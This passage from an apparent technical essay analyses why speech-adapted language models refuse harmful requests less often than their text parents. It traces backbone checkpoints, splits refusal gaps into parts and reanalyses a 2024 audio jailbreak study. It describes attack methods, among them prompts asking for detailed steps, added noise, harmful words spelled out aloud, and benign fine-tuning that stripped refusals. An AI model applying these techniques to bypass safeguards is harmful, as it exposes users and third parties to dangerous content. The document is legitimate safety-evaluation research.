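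Qwen2-Audio may therefore have refusals that Qwen-7B never had, so Qwen-7B alone can't explain how it behaves. A comparison of the two could show a net gain in refusals even if an earlier training stage weakened them and DPO later repaired the loss.

### Speech models that start from LLaMA or Vicuna

In *SpeechGPT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) started from LLaMA-13B, a base checkpoint. SpeechGPT uses discrete speech tokens, so they first enlarged LLaMA's vocabulary and gave each new token a random embedding, while keeping the embeddings of the existing words. Training then had three stages:

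1. The model learned to predict the next speech token in 60,000 hours of unlabelled audiobooks.
2. It learned to transcribe speech and read text aloud from 9 million pairs of speech and text, mixed with written conversations from a public dataset called moss-002-sft.
3. It learned to answer spoken instructions by way of text, using 37,969 of those same conversations converted to speech. This stage trained only a LoRA correction.

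LLaMA was not a chat model, so SpeechGPT learned to be an assistant entirely during speech adaptation. Zhang and colleagues don't mention safety data, but they present one reply as a sign that the model is harmless as well as helpful. When a user asks out loud how to cheat their parents, SpeechGPT answers that this "is not a good idea" and could harm the relationship. One mild example is weak evidence, but the reply sounds much more like a chatbot than like LLaMA's blunt claims not to know how. It probably came from the written conversations, which would mean that speech adaptation added some caution.

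Tang and colleagues left Vicuna's weights unchanged. Because SALMONN tended to transcribe everything, they ended its training with an extra stage of just 12 steps, each using one story that SALMONN, with its LoRA correction turned down, had generated about an audio clip. Neither this stage nor the twelve instruction tasks before it appears to include harmful requests, so the training did not reinforce whatever tendency to refuse Vicuna had copied from ChatGPT.

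Tang and colleagues give Vicuna's size but not its version. This matters a little because Zong and colleagues measured refusal rates for version 1.5, and an earlier version could refuse at a different rate.

### Two ways to adapt Llama 3

LLaMA-Omni has the most clearly identified starting checkpoint. In *LLaMA-Omni*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2024) name Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and link to its download page. They trained the connector and the language model together for three passes over 200,000 spoken instructions, then froze both and trained a separate component to produce speech. They don't mention LoRA, so they presumably updated all of the language model's weights.

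The instructions came from two public text datasets. About 50,000 were from Alpaca, which covers a wide range of topics, and 150,000 were opening questions from UltraChat, mostly about the world. Fang and colleagues used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a larger chat model, to reword each instruction to sound spoken, with an occasional "um", and to write short replies, which average about 40 tokens.

Meta trained the larger model to refuse as well, so it may have declined any harmful instructions it was given. But nothing suggests that Fang and colleagues looked for such instructions, and they asked for replies that were "very concise and to the point". LLaMA-Omni started from a safety-trained model and then got three passes of training on brief, cooperative answers, so it is a good model for testing whether speech training destroys refusals.

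DiVA (Distilled Voice Assistant) started from a similar text model but was trained in almost the opposite way. In *Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data*, Held, Li and colleagues (2024) froze the language model, Llama, and used no instruction data. They trained the encoder and connector so that Llama would respond to a recording as it does to the written transcript.

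They did this with two losses. One pulls the connector's last few vectors towards the embeddings of the words in the transcript. The other concerns the reply:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reply}} = \lVert h_{\text{audio}} - h_{\text{text}} \rVert_2$$

Here $h_{\text{audio}}$ and $h_{\text{text}}$ are the language model's final internal vectors just before it starts to answer the recording and the transcript, respectively. A frozen output layer converts each vector into token probabilities, so equal vectors give the same probabilities for the first token of the reply.

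Held and colleagues matched only this first token, to save computation. This choice suits refusals, because the opening of a reply mostly determines whether it is a refusal. But the training recordings are about 3,500 hours of volunteers reading sentences aloud, and probably few of those sentences are harmful requests, so DiVA would have to generalise from ordinary sentences to harmful requests.

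Some evidence suggests that the frozen model's habits, including the bad ones, carry over to speech. Llama 3 answers yes when asked whether a passage is humorous, even when the text is obviously serious, and DiVA answered yes more than 90% of the time on recordings. Both models also tend to write Chinese and Japanese translations in the Latin alphabet. If these habits carry over, refusals plausibly do too.

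Freezing the backbone is not enough to preserve refusals. When Held and colleagues dropped the reply loss and kept only the loss that aligns the connector's vectors with the transcript, the model's output was often incoherent, even though its backbone was the same frozen Llama. Many of its replies to harmful requests would presumably have been non-answers.

LLaMA-Omni started from Llama 3.1 and DiVA from Llama 3, and they also differ in training data and connectors. Comparing them therefore doesn't isolate the effect of training the backbone rather than freezing it.

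### Three doubtful entries

Xie and Wu (2024) write in *Mini-Omni* that they built their small voice assistant from "Qwen2-0.5B". Alibaba uses that name for the base checkpoint and adds "Instruct" for the chat version, but speech researchers often drop the suffix, so Mini-Omni could have started from either. The paper also reports 24 layers and an internal width of 896, but these figures don't identify the checkpoint because both versions share the same architecture.

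For Mini-Omni, the later training may matter more than the text model it started from. Xie and Wu first trained only the adapters around the language model, then trained the language model to reply to audio, and finally trained all the weights together. Of the about 490,000 question-and-answer items used in the last stage, about 367,000 came from hh-rlhf, a dataset Anthropic published to teach models to be helpful and harmless. It includes many conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers.

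Each conversation in hh-rlhf comes in two versions, one with the reply a human rater preferred and one with the reply the rater rejected. Xie and Wu don't specify which they used, but they say GPT-4o generated their assistant dataset. GPT-4o may have written new replies, in which case it would have declined many of the harmful requests. So Mini-Omni's speech adaptation data probably included a good number of refusals, whichever version of Qwen2 the model started from.

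The entries for VITA and Moshi come from a list of "Base LLMs" that Chen and colleagues compiled for VoiceBench. For VITA, the list gives Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1, which is Mistral's name for the base checkpoint of its Mixtral model. For Moshi, the list gives Helium, a text model from Moshi's developer, Kyutai, but not the stage of Helium's training that Moshi started from. Chen and colleagues could not compare Moshi's replies to typed and spoken versions of the same request because Moshi accepted only spoken requests when they tested it.

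### Why published lists disagree

Second-hand lists like this one are convenient but not very reliable. Held and colleagues compiled a similar list, and in several places it conflicts with what the developers of each model wrote:

| Speech model | Its developers | Held and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | Vicuna | Alpaca | Not listed |
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | Qwen-7B | Qwen Chat | Not listed |
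| Qwen2-Audio | Qwen-7B | Qwen2 Instruct | Qwen-7B |
| DiVA | Llama 3 | Llama 3 | LLaMA-3-8B |

The error for SALMONN is fairly harmless, since Alpaca, like Vicuna, is a LLaMA model trained on an OpenAI model's output. The entry for Qwen-Audio-Chat matters more, because it would make weak refusals look like damage to a safety-trained model.

The word "base" causes some of the confusion, because speech researchers often call any text model they build on the "base LLM", even an instruction-tuned one. *LLaMA-Omni 2* (2025) uses the term for Qwen2.5 Instruct models. Chen and colleagues list both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B in their column of base LLMs.

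The names of speech models can also mislead. LLaMA-Omni 2 starts from Qwen models, and Qwen2-Audio apparently doesn't start from Qwen2. "Qwen2 Instruct" in Held and colleagues' list may be a guess based on the speech model's name. Citations seldom identify the checkpoint, because one technical report often covers both the base and chat versions of a text model.

These ambiguities make it easy to miss that some speech models have no safety-trained parent. Held and colleagues write that many open text models have already been "extensively refined" to be helpful and harmless, so the remaining task is to transfer this behaviour to audio. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* proposes a mechanism that depends on a similar assumption. The assumption of a safety-trained parent is fair for DiVA and LLaMA-Omni but wrong for Qwen-Audio-Chat and SpeechGPT. For SALMONN it holds only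 indirectly, through what Vicuna copied from ChatGPT.

### How to check a parent

When a paper is vague about the starting checkpoint, the code that loads the model is often more precise. For DiVA, Held and colleagues write only "Llama 3", and Chen and colleagues write "LLaMA-3-8B", which would normally mean Meta's base checkpoint. But the code for a DiVA variant on the model-sharing site Hugging Face loads Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chat version. A user reported on the main version's Hugging Face page that it also seems to download that model, which requires an access token. DiVA therefore almost certainly started from the chat version. Downloading Meta's original weights also fits with Held and colleagues' statement that they left them unchanged.

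Anyone with the weights can also check a suspected parent checkpoint by comparing the two models' weights directly. If the developers froze the language model during speech training, its weights should match the parent's exactly. Alibaba released both Qwen-Audio, the checkpoint from the end of audio pretraining, and Qwen-Audio-Chat. The language model in Qwen-Audio should be identical to Qwen-7B, apart from any embeddings added for new tokens, and different from Qwen-7B-Chat.

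If the developers did train the backbone, the match will not be exact, but distances can still help. Suppose a speech model and a chat model both come from the same base weights $W$, so that their weights are $W + \Delta_s$ and $W + \Delta_c$. The squared distance between the speech model and the base is $\lVert \Delta_s \rVert^2$, while the squared distance between the speech model and the chat model is

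$$\lVert \Delta_s - \Delta_c \rVert^2 = \lVert \Delta_s \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta_c \rVert^2 - 2\,\langle \Delta_s, \Delta_c \rangle$$

The last term measures how far the two kinds of training moved the weights in the same direction. If the speech model started from the base checkpoint, it will be closer to that checkpoint than to the chat model, unless this overlap is large. If it started from the chat model, it should be closer to the chat model. Both versions of Qwen2-0.5B are public, so this comparison could probably show which one Mini-Omni started from without help from its developers.

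## How to tell a lost refusal from one that was never there

Speech adaptation can only remove a refusal that the text model already had. To claim a loss, a researcher therefore has to compare the speech model with a baseline representing the model before speech adaptation, and the size of the measured loss depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

### Three baselines

Qwen-Audio-Chat has three possible baselines, each of which answers a different question:

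| Baseline | For Qwen-Audio-Chat | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Parent checkpoint | Qwen-7B | Did speech adaptation change how often the model refuses? |
| Sibling chat model | Qwen-7B-Chat | Does the speech model refuse as often as the text chatbot from the same base? |
| Counterfactual model | Qwen-7B-Chat after the same audio training (hypothetical) | Would a safety-trained parent have led to more refusals? |

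Only the comparison with the parent measures loss in the ordinary sense, since Qwen-7B-Chat's safety training was never in the speech model.

The sibling is still a sensible baseline for a company that runs Qwen-7B-Chat and is thinking of switching to Qwen-Audio-Chat. The company needs to know how much safety it would lose, whatever the reason. Yang and colleagues used Qwen-7B-Chat as the baseline for both Qwen speech models, so their average safety drop of 45.15 points measures that loss, although they interpret it as an effect of multimodal training.

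The counterfactual model matters most to a developer choosing a backbone, but someone has to build it, because a safety-trained text model's refusal rate doesn't show how many of its refusals would survive speech adaptation. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran a comparable experiment with images in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* They trained two chat models with the same architecture on the same image data: Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had put through RLHF, and Tulu-2, which had only had supervised fine-tuning.

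Before the image training, Llama-2-Chat had an average attack success rate of 10.4% on two sets of typed harmful requests. Afterwards its rate was 54.4%, compared with 64.7% for the model built on Tulu-2. Choosing Llama-2-Chat over Tulu-2 therefore lowered the finished model's rate on typed requests by only about 10 points. A developer who had looked only at the 10.4% would probably have expected a much larger difference.

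### Splitting the gap

Suppose a speech model refuses far fewer spoken requests than a good text chatbot refuses typed ones. Let $r$ be the refusal rate, $A$ a safety-trained reference model, $P$ the parent checkpoint and $S$ the speech model. The gap then splits into three parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
r(A,\text{text}) - r(S,\text{speech}) ={}& [\,r(A,\text{text}) - r(P,\text{text})\,] \\
&+ [\,r(P,\text{text}) - r(S,\text{text})\,] \\
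&+ [\,r(S,\text{text}) - r(S,\text{speech})\,]
\end{aligned}
$$

- The **backbone deficit**, $r(A,\text{text}) - r(P,\text{text})$, is how much less the parent refuses than the reference model.
- The **adaptation loss**, $r(P,\text{text}) - r(S,\text{text})$, is how much less the speech model refuses than its own parent when both get typed requests.
- The **speech-input effect**, $r(S,\text{text}) - r(S,\text{speech})$, is how much less the speech model refuses when the same request is spoken.

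The equation always holds because the two middle rates are each added once and subtracted once. But its parts are meaningful only if all four rates come from the same requests and use the same method of counting refusals.

Here is an invented example:

| Model and input | Refusal rate (invented) |
|---|---|
| Reference model, typed | 95% |
| Parent, typed | 40% |
| Speech model, typed | 35% |
| Speech model, spoken | 20% |

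The total gap of 75 points consists of 55 points of backbone deficit, 5 of adaptation loss and 15 of speech-input effect. A researcher who used the reference model as the "before" model would report that speech adaptation had caused a 60-point loss on typed requests (95 minus 35), twelve times the actual loss. Other developers might then focus on gentler speech training, which could recover at most 5 points.

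A similar measure, the "text understanding gap", already exists for ordinary question answering. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) describes it as a comparison between a speech model's performance on spoken input and the original text model's performance on the same words in writing. For refusals, this gap would be the sum of the adaptation loss and the speech-input effect, or 20 points in the example.

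The adaptation loss can also be negative. Suppose another team starts from the same parent but includes written refusals in its instruction data, and its speech model refuses 70% of typed requests and 50% of spoken ones. The total gap is 45 points, the sum of a backbone deficit of 55, an adaptation loss of −30 and a speech-input effect of 20. Training raised the refusal rate on typed requests by 30 points, but the rate is still 25 points below the reference model's, so comparing only those two models would wrongly suggest a loss.

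Something like this happens in practice, at least when developers train a finished speech model further. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, fine-tuning the speech model Kimi-Audio on a random half of a harmless dataset lowered the model's attack success rate on AdvBench from 4.62% to 2.88%.

However, a lower attack success rate doesn't always mean more refusals. Yang and colleagues found that the smaller SALMONN gave fewer harmful answers to typed questions than Vicuna did, which they attributed to a large number of irrelevant replies. SALMONN's adaptation loss would be negative if it were calculated from attack success rates, making its training look protective. Researchers using the split should therefore count refusals directly and report non-answers separately.

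Refusal rates can also hide changes that cancel out. On 100 requests, a fall from 40 refusals to 35 could mean that speech adaptation removed 5 refusals and added none, or that it removed 20 and added 15. For a similar reason, Billa compares systems question by question, using McNemar's test, which counts only the items on which two systems differ. If speech adaptation had no systematic effect, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 15 would occur about half the time, and one as uneven as 5 to 0 about 6% of the time. Neither split would be strong evidence of loss, so a 5-point difference should be tested on more requests.

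### Where the split can mislead

If the parent model refuses only 5% of requests, its refusal rate can fall by at most 5 percentage points. A training recipe that destroys every refusal then looks almost as harmless as one that preserves them all. A small adaptation loss is therefore weak evidence that a recipe is safe, unless the parent refused often. Dividing the loss by the parent's refusal rate helps a little, because a fall from 5% to zero then counts as a 100% loss, but on 100 requests that figure would be based on only five replies.

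Very low refusal rates also hinder other kinds of research. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, wanted to find out which parts of a speech model its refusals depend on, but they dropped LLaMA-Omni because it refused almost nothing to begin with. LLaMA-Omni has a safety-trained parent, so its adaptation loss can still be measured and could be very large.

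A test that is too easy causes the opposite problem and can hide a backbone deficit, as plain AdvBench does with Vicuna's.

If the parent text model is a base checkpoint, the split between lost refusals and those that were never there also depends on the chat template. For this reason, Kissane and colleagues warn against relying on the exact refusal rates in *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (2024).

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example of how formatting can affect a model's answers to unsafe questions in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They supplied the first tokens of each reply and let the base model Olmo-3-7B write the rest. When "Okay" came after a full stop and a blank line, the model gave harmful answers to 0.2% of XSTest's unsafe questions. Changing only the punctuation and spacing around the word raised this to 42.4%. In their sample replies,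 the model reasons about the request after the first opening and goes straight into instructions after the second. A chat template ends where the reply begins, so its last few characters could plausibly have a similar effect.

In the invented example, suppose a different template raised the parent's refusal rate from 40% to 70%. The backbone deficit would shrink from 55 points to 25 and the adaptation loss would grow from 5 to 35, but their sum would stay at 60. Researchers should test the parent with the same template as the speech model, then repeat the test with one or two others. If the split changes a lot between templates, they should report a range.

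A stricter reference model raises both the backbone deficit and the total gap but doesn't change the other two parts. A subtler problem, which economists know from studying pay gaps, is that the size of a part can depend on which group's rate is used to calculate it. IZA World of Labor's *Identifying and measuring economic discrimination* gives an example in which men have 14 years of schooling and earn $2 for each year, while women have 12 years and earn $1 for each. The two extra years of schooling account for $2 of the $16 gap at the women's rate and $4 at the men's rate, and both calculations are correct.

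The same thing happens with refusals, because the split measures adaptation loss only on the parent the developers used. In the example, speech adaptation removed an eighth of the parent's refusals (5 points out of 40). If it also removed an eighth of the reference model's refusals, that model's rate would fall from 95% to about 83%. The 60-point gap on typed requests would then consist of 12 points of adaptation loss and 48 points due to the choice of backbone. But the same training might do much more damage to a safety-trained model, as it did in Lee and colleagues' experiment with images. If it lowered the reference model's rate to 45%, adaptation would account for 50 points and the choice of backbone for only 10. The four rates in the table fit both possibilities, so the only way to tell which is right is to build the counterfactual model.

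Even a careful split of scores doesn't establish causes, since such decompositions are "accounting exercises based on correlations" (IZA World of Labor). The adaptation loss comes closest to a causal estimate because the speech model was made from the parent, but it combines the effects of every training stage and dataset used to make it. The backbone deficit is harder to interpret because the reference model and the parent may differ in size, age and pretraining data as well as safety training. A deficit of 55 points therefore doesn't mean that safety training would have added 55 points.

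Scores also can't be used to determine how a model arrives at a refusal, so researchers have to change something inside the model to find out. In the speech model Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee could tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly from the internal vectors at layer 8. But removing that difference at layer 8 hardly changed the model's preference for opening its reply with a refusal, while doing the same at layer 16 reduced the preference sharply.

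### The argument that the backbone is to blame

The claim "this model refuses weakly because of its backbone" rests on four premises:

1. The speech model's parent is the checkpoint that the claim names.
2. That parent seldom refuses under the same test.
3. Speech adaptation changed this little.
4. No later training stage should have supplied the missing refusals.

The first premise is open to dispute for Qwen2-Audio, because Billa gives its backbone as Qwen2-7B, while Chu and colleagues name Qwen-7B. The backbone matters for Billa's results because Billa compared each speech model with a pipeline made of Whisper and the speech model's own backbone, to separate the effect of the audio components from that of the text model. For the speech model Ultravox, replacing a mismatched text model in the pipeline with the right one raised agreement on a commonsense quiz from 0.65 to 0.78 (Cohen's kappa).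 For Qwen2-Audio, switching the pipeline to Qwen2-7B made little difference overall, and on a sentiment task it lowered agreement from 0.62 to 0.54.

Billa concludes that Qwen2-Audio works differently from a pipeline. But if Qwen2-Audio's developers are right about which text model it was built from, Billa never tested a pipeline using that model, and some of the disagreement between the two systems may come from the difference in text models. Using Qwen2-7B's refusals to explain Qwen2-Audio's would have the same problem.

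Showing that refusal was never present in the text model requires measuring that model's refusal rate. Its training history is not enough, because a model can pick up refusals by copying them from its training data, as Vicuna did. If the text model is a base checkpoint, the rate should stay low under several prompt templates.

More direct evidence also counts against assuming that speech adaptation changes little. Llama-2-Chat's attack success rate rose by 44 points even though Lee and colleagues had removed unsafe text and images from their training data. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* reports that fine-tuning Kimi-Audio on the quarter of a harmless dataset closest in meaning to harmful requests raised its attack success rate on AdvBench from 4.62% to 87.12%. Fine-tuning on a random quarter of the same dataset raised it only to 5.38%. Since the choice of harmless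 examples alone can make that much difference, nobody can assume that a new training recipe does little damage or a lot.

These results count most against the backbone explanation when the parent refused often. If the parent refused only 5% of requests, the third premise is nearly guaranteed for typed requests, because adaptation had few refusals to remove. For spoken requests, the explanation also requires that speech input has little effect on refusal, which the parent's refusal rate can't guarantee. For example, a speech model might have learned to refuse during adaptation, but refuse only when the request is typed.

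The fourth premise is doubtful for Qwen2-Audio because of its preference training. If that training covered harmful requests, its failure would partly explain the weak refusals.

For models with no such stage, the premise is partly about responsibility. One can argue that developers who add no safety data are responsible for the result whatever the parent model was like, because they chose the parent and turned it into an assistant. This objection is stronger because a model needs little data to learn a basic tendency to refuse. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base checkpoints on 1,024 general instructions and 256 safety examples, with the safety replies worded in several ways. Depending on the wording, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B complied with 1% to 6% of AdvBench requests.

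On four harder test sets, Kim and Kim's Llama models still complied with 20% to 25% of requests on average. The Llama model trained on ordinary refusals answered only 39% of XSTest's harmless questions. All these requests were typed, so a speech developer would have to check separately whether the refusals carry over to spoken requests.

The objection is fair about responsibility, but it doesn't refute the causal claim. A weak parent text model and a lack of safety data can both be causes, since changing either one would have produced a model that refuses more. In the invented example, a few hundred refusals in the instruction data might have turned the adaptation loss of 5 points into a gain, but the backbone deficit would still have been 55 points.

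## The 2024 comparison of speech models with their backbones, recalculated

Yang and colleagues tested four open speech models alongside the text models they took to be the backbones. Their results include all but one of the measurements needed to split the safety gap into its parts. The headline figure for the two Qwen speech models is the sum of two different effects.

They put the 350 FigStep questions to each speech model in three ways:

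1. Plain: the typed question and nothing else.
2. Prompted: the typed question inside a longer prompt, which presents it as the content of a recording and asks for detailed steps.
3. Spoken: the question in a synthetic voice from Google, with the request for detailed steps typed alongside.

The text models got only the first two. Llama Guard 3 judged five replies to every question, and the team ran the experiment three times and averaged the results, so each cell of the table below is based on 5,250 replies. Each cell gives the attack success rate by attempt, then by question, both in percent.

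| Model | Plain | Prompted | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 2.17 / 8.10 | 7.09 / 21.81 | – |
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | 7.47 / 19.71 | 19.49 / 44.00 | 56.65 / 77.24 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.59 / 20.95 | 10.93 / 28.48 | 28.11 / 56.67 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 39.96 / 68.19 | 61.68 / 80.86 | – |
| SALMONN-7B | 24.00 / 32.76 | 50.46 / 63.90 | 52.06 / 67.33 |
| Vicuna-13B v1.1 | 21.26 / 48.76 | 61.77 / 76.38 | – |
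| SALMONN-13B | 38.86 / 45.43 | 62.57 / 70.29 | 68.76 / 75.33 |

The 2024 preprint and the version presented at the NAACL conference in April 2025 give the same figures. The abstract gives an average attack success rate of 69.14% on spoken questions, the mean of the four by-question rates in the last column. The mean of the by-attempt rates is 51.4%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the team also tested, gave a harmful reply to fewer than 2% of the questions in every setting.

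### Where the 45.15 points come from

According to Yang and colleagues, the two Qwen speech models show an average safety drop of 45.15% compared with "their LLM backbone on the text version of same questions". It would be natural to read this as a comparison on typed questions throughout. But the only way to get the number from the table is

$$\frac{(77.24 - 21.81) + (56.67 - 21.81)}{2} \approx 45.15$$

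The 77.24 and 56.67 are the speech models' rates on spoken questions, while 21.81 is Qwen-7B-Chat's rate on typed ones. The calculation therefore changes the model and the form of the input at the same time. Since the speech models also answered the prompted questions in writing, the two changes are easy to separate:

| Difference in rate by question, in points | Qwen-Audio-Chat | Qwen2-Audio | Average |
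|---|---|---|---|
| Speech model, typed, minus Qwen-7B-Chat, typed | 22.19 | 6.67 | 14.43 |
| Speech model, spoken, minus speech model, typed | 33.24 | 28.19 | 30.72 |
| Total | 55.43 | 34.86 | 45.15 |

About two thirds of the reported drop appears only when the question is spoken. When counted by attempt instead, the total drop is 35.29 points, of which 8.12 appear with typed questions and the other 27.17 (77%) appear only with spoken ones.

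The 6.67-point difference for Qwen2-Audio is also close to what chance could produce. With 350 questions, the margin of error on a difference between two rates of this size is about 6 points, if we treat the two sets of results as independent samples.

### Why 14.43 points is not the adaptation loss

The remaining 14.43-point difference is between models given the same kind of input. It doesn't isolate the effect of speech adaptation, because the comparison uses Qwen-7B-Chat rather than the parent checkpoint. Qwen-Audio-Chat started from Qwen-7B, and according to its developers, Qwen2-Audio did too.

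Let $x$ be the share of prompted questions to which Qwen-7B itself would give at least one harmful reply in five tries. For Qwen-Audio-Chat, the typed difference then splits into

$$44.00 - 21.81 = (44.00 - x) + (x - 21.81)$$

The first bracket is the change during speech adaptation. The second is the difference between the base checkpoint and the chat model, which has nothing to do with audio. Speech adaptation accounts for all 22.19 points if $x$ is 21.81, and for none of them if $x$ is 44. If $x$ is 70, speech adaptation made the model 26 points safer on typed requests, although the model appears to become less safe in the published comparison.

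For the two speech models together, the break-even point is 36.24% by question, or 15.21% by attempt. If Qwen-7B gives harmful answers more often than that, speech adaptation did not on average raise the rate of harmful answers to typed requests. A base checkpoint could easily exceed 15% on a prompt that asks for detailed steps, since both Vicunas reached 62%, but this is a guess. It might also produce so much irrelevant text that its rate stays low.

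When users type the plain question, only 7.47% of Qwen-Audio-Chat's replies are harmful, far below the 21% and 40% of the two Vicunas. This makes it hard to believe that the model never learned to refuse harmful requests. Some of the other 92.53% may be refusals that came from Qwen-7B's pretraining, or from the text-only examples that Chu and colleagues included in the instruction data. They may also be irrelevant replies from a model that learned mostly to answer questions about recordings. The published results don't separate refusals from irrelevant replies here, because the team analysed the wording of replies only for spoken questions.

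Some conclusions still hold after the change of starting point. Both Qwen speech models give more harmful answers to typed questions than Qwen-7B-Chat does, with either prompt and either counting method. This matters to anyone switching between them. The measured difference between typed and spoken questions is also valid, because it compares each speech model with itself and so doesn't depend on which text model it was built from.

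The third conclusion comes from comparing the two speech models with each other. Qwen2-Audio's rate on spoken questions is 20.57 points lower than Qwen-Audio-Chat's. If both started from Qwen-7B, their parent can't explain this difference, so it must come from how Alibaba trained them afterwards. Preference training is one candidate, but the two models also differ in their audio training. (If Billa is right that Qwen2-Audio started from Qwen2-7B, the inference fails.)

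### What speech adds, and what the typed instruction adds

The 30.72 points for speech look like a general weakness in how these models handle spoken requests. But they depend heavily on the typed line asking for detailed steps. Qwen2-Audio can also respond to a recording with no typed text at all, and an appendix to the study gives its results in this mode. Together with the main results, they make a two-by-two comparison:

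| Qwen2-Audio, rate by question | Typed question | Spoken question |
|---|---|---|
| Without the request for detailed steps | 20.95% | 25.43% |
| With the request for detailed steps | 28.48% | 56.67% |

Speaking the question instead of typing it adds 28.19 points with the extra line but only 4.48 without it. Without the line, Qwen2-Audio's 25.43% on spoken questions is 17.33 points above Qwen-7B-Chat's 8.10% on typed ones, and 12.85 of those points already appear when Qwen2-Audio's questions are typed. So most of the gap appears with text when the line is left out, but with speech when it is included.

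The comparison isn't perfect, since the typed version of the prompt also contains the words that present the question as a recording. Still, the size of the interaction suggests that the problem is the combination of a spoken question and a typed instruction. The typed part contains nothing objectionable, and the model has to connect it with the recording to recognise the request as harmful. People who talk to a voice assistant mostly don't add a typed instruction, so the smaller figure is probably more relevant to them. There is no audio-only result for Qwen-Audio-Chat.

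In another experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the harmful question in writing and added 2 to 14 seconds of audio, either silence or random noise. For Qwen-Audio-Chat, this changed the by-question rate by up to 32.58 points. The rate without audio was 19.71%, so this must have been an increase, to about 52%.

These recordings contained no harmful speech, and the typed question was the same as before. Yet in the worst case the effect was almost as large as the 33.24-point increase that spoken questions produced for Qwen-Audio-Chat in the main test. The model's failure to refuse spoken requests may therefore have little to do with misunderstanding them. Just adding audio to the prompt seems to be enough to change how it responds.

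The training data may explain this, since any refusals in it were probably in the text-only examples. The model could have learned to be cautious in typed conversations and to answer when there was a recording. If so, no refusal of spoken requests was ever lost, because the text model took no audio and nobody taught the speech model to refuse spoken requests. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* gives a similar explanation of why refusals of spoken requests are fragile.

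With SALMONN, by contrast, silence barely changed the rate for either model size, but random noise had a significant effect on both and kept the rate high at every length. So the content of the recording mattered more than its presence.

Speech can also weaken Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusals, which are very reliable on ordinary requests. The team had GPT-4 Turbo simplify each of 50 AdvBench requests to a question with a single harmful word. They then removed that word and spelled it letter by letter. In a long prompt, they told Gemini to join the letters and answer the completed question without naming the word. Gemini gave a harmful reply to 27.33% of the questions when the letters were typed and 70.67% when they were spoken.

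Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have been trained on several kinds of input from the start instead of being adapted from a text model, though they can't verify this. If they are right, its 43-point difference between text and speech arose without adapting a finished text model to speech. A large difference between text and speech is therefore weak evidence that adaptation damaged a backbone.

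The team also looked for an explanation in the models' internal vectors. They used GPT-4 Turbo to write a harmless counterpart to each of the 350 questions, recorded each model's final vector for both versions, and projected the vectors onto a plane with t-SNE. In Qwen-Audio-Chat, harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups when typed but were mixed when spoken. In Qwen2-Audio, they remained partly separate in speech, and in SALMONN, they were mixed in both text and speech.

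This agrees with the attack success rates, but the way the questions are paired weakens it as evidence about safety. "How can someone manufacture illegal drugs?" is paired with a question about how someone can prevent it. A model could separate many such pairs by the word "prevent" alone, without representing harmfulness. The groups might then mix for spoken questions only because the model registers individual words less clearly in speech.

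### SALMONN against Vicuna

Yang and colleagues compared SALMONN with Vicuna, the text model Tang and colleagues built it on, at the same size. They give the Vicuna version as 1.5 for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger. If these versions are correct, the differences on typed questions show how speech adaptation changed the rate of harmful answers.

| Change from Vicuna to SALMONN, in points | By attempt | By question |
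|---|---|---|
| 7B, plain | −15.96 | −35.43 |
| 7B, prompted | −11.22 | −16.96 |
| 13B, plain | +17.60 | −3.33 |
| 13B, prompted | +0.80 | −6.09 |

Measured by question, every change is a decrease, so SALMONN looks safer than Vicuna. The team rejects that reading and attributes the decrease to SALMONN's many irrelevant replies. The NAACL version adds that the larger SALMONN is more capable and gives fewer irrelevant replies, which would explain why it scores worse than the smaller one.

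The row for the larger model on plain questions doesn't fit the general pattern. The share of attempts that got a harmful reply rose from 21.26% for Vicuna-13B to 38.86% for SALMONN-13B, but the share of questions with at least one harmful reply hardly changed. Dividing the first share by the second shows that, among questions that got any harmful reply, an average of 2.2 replies in five were harmful for Vicuna-13B and 4.3 for SALMONN-13B.

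Vicuna-13B often gave a harmful answer to a question on one try and not on the next. SALMONN-13B gave harmful answers to about as many questions, but did so on nearly every try. Whatever kept Vicuna from answering on some tries had mostly stopped working in SALMONN. The per-question rate barely reflects this loss, because it counts a question as answered after a single harmful reply.

SALMONN's replies may vary less in general, which could explain part of the change. Training on transcription and other tasks with one correct answer could make a model's wording more predictable, so that five attempts produce similar replies. But less variety alone should make some questions consistently safe and others consistently harmful, leaving the average by attempt about the same, so it doesn't explain an increase of 17.60 points.

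The increase almost disappears when the prompt asks for detailed steps, with harmful replies from Vicuna-13B at 61.77% and from SALMONN-13B at 62.57%. That request alone had tripled Vicuna's rate. Perhaps speech adaptation removes the same refusals that a mildly encouraging prompt overcomes. Whether speech adaptation appears to have harmed Vicuna-13B therefore depends on the prompt, since the rate of harmful answers to the plain questions nearly doubled.

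This result is evidence that a weak backbone does not fully explain SALMONN's weak refusals. Vicuna had no safety training, but about 79% of the 13-billion-parameter model's replies to plain questions were not harmful, so speech training could have made it much less safe. Vicuna was still clearly weak even without an audio encoder, giving harmful answers to prompted questions nearly nine times as often as Qwen-7B-Chat did.

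Yang and colleagues don't say which chat template each model received. If Vicuna got its usual system prompt and SALMONN did not, some of the 17.60 points could come from that difference. The opposite results for the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter SALMONN models also don't show that larger models lose more, because the two are built on different versions of Vicuna. The smaller model uses version 1.5, which starts from Llama 2, and the larger uses version 1.1, which starts from the original LLaMA.

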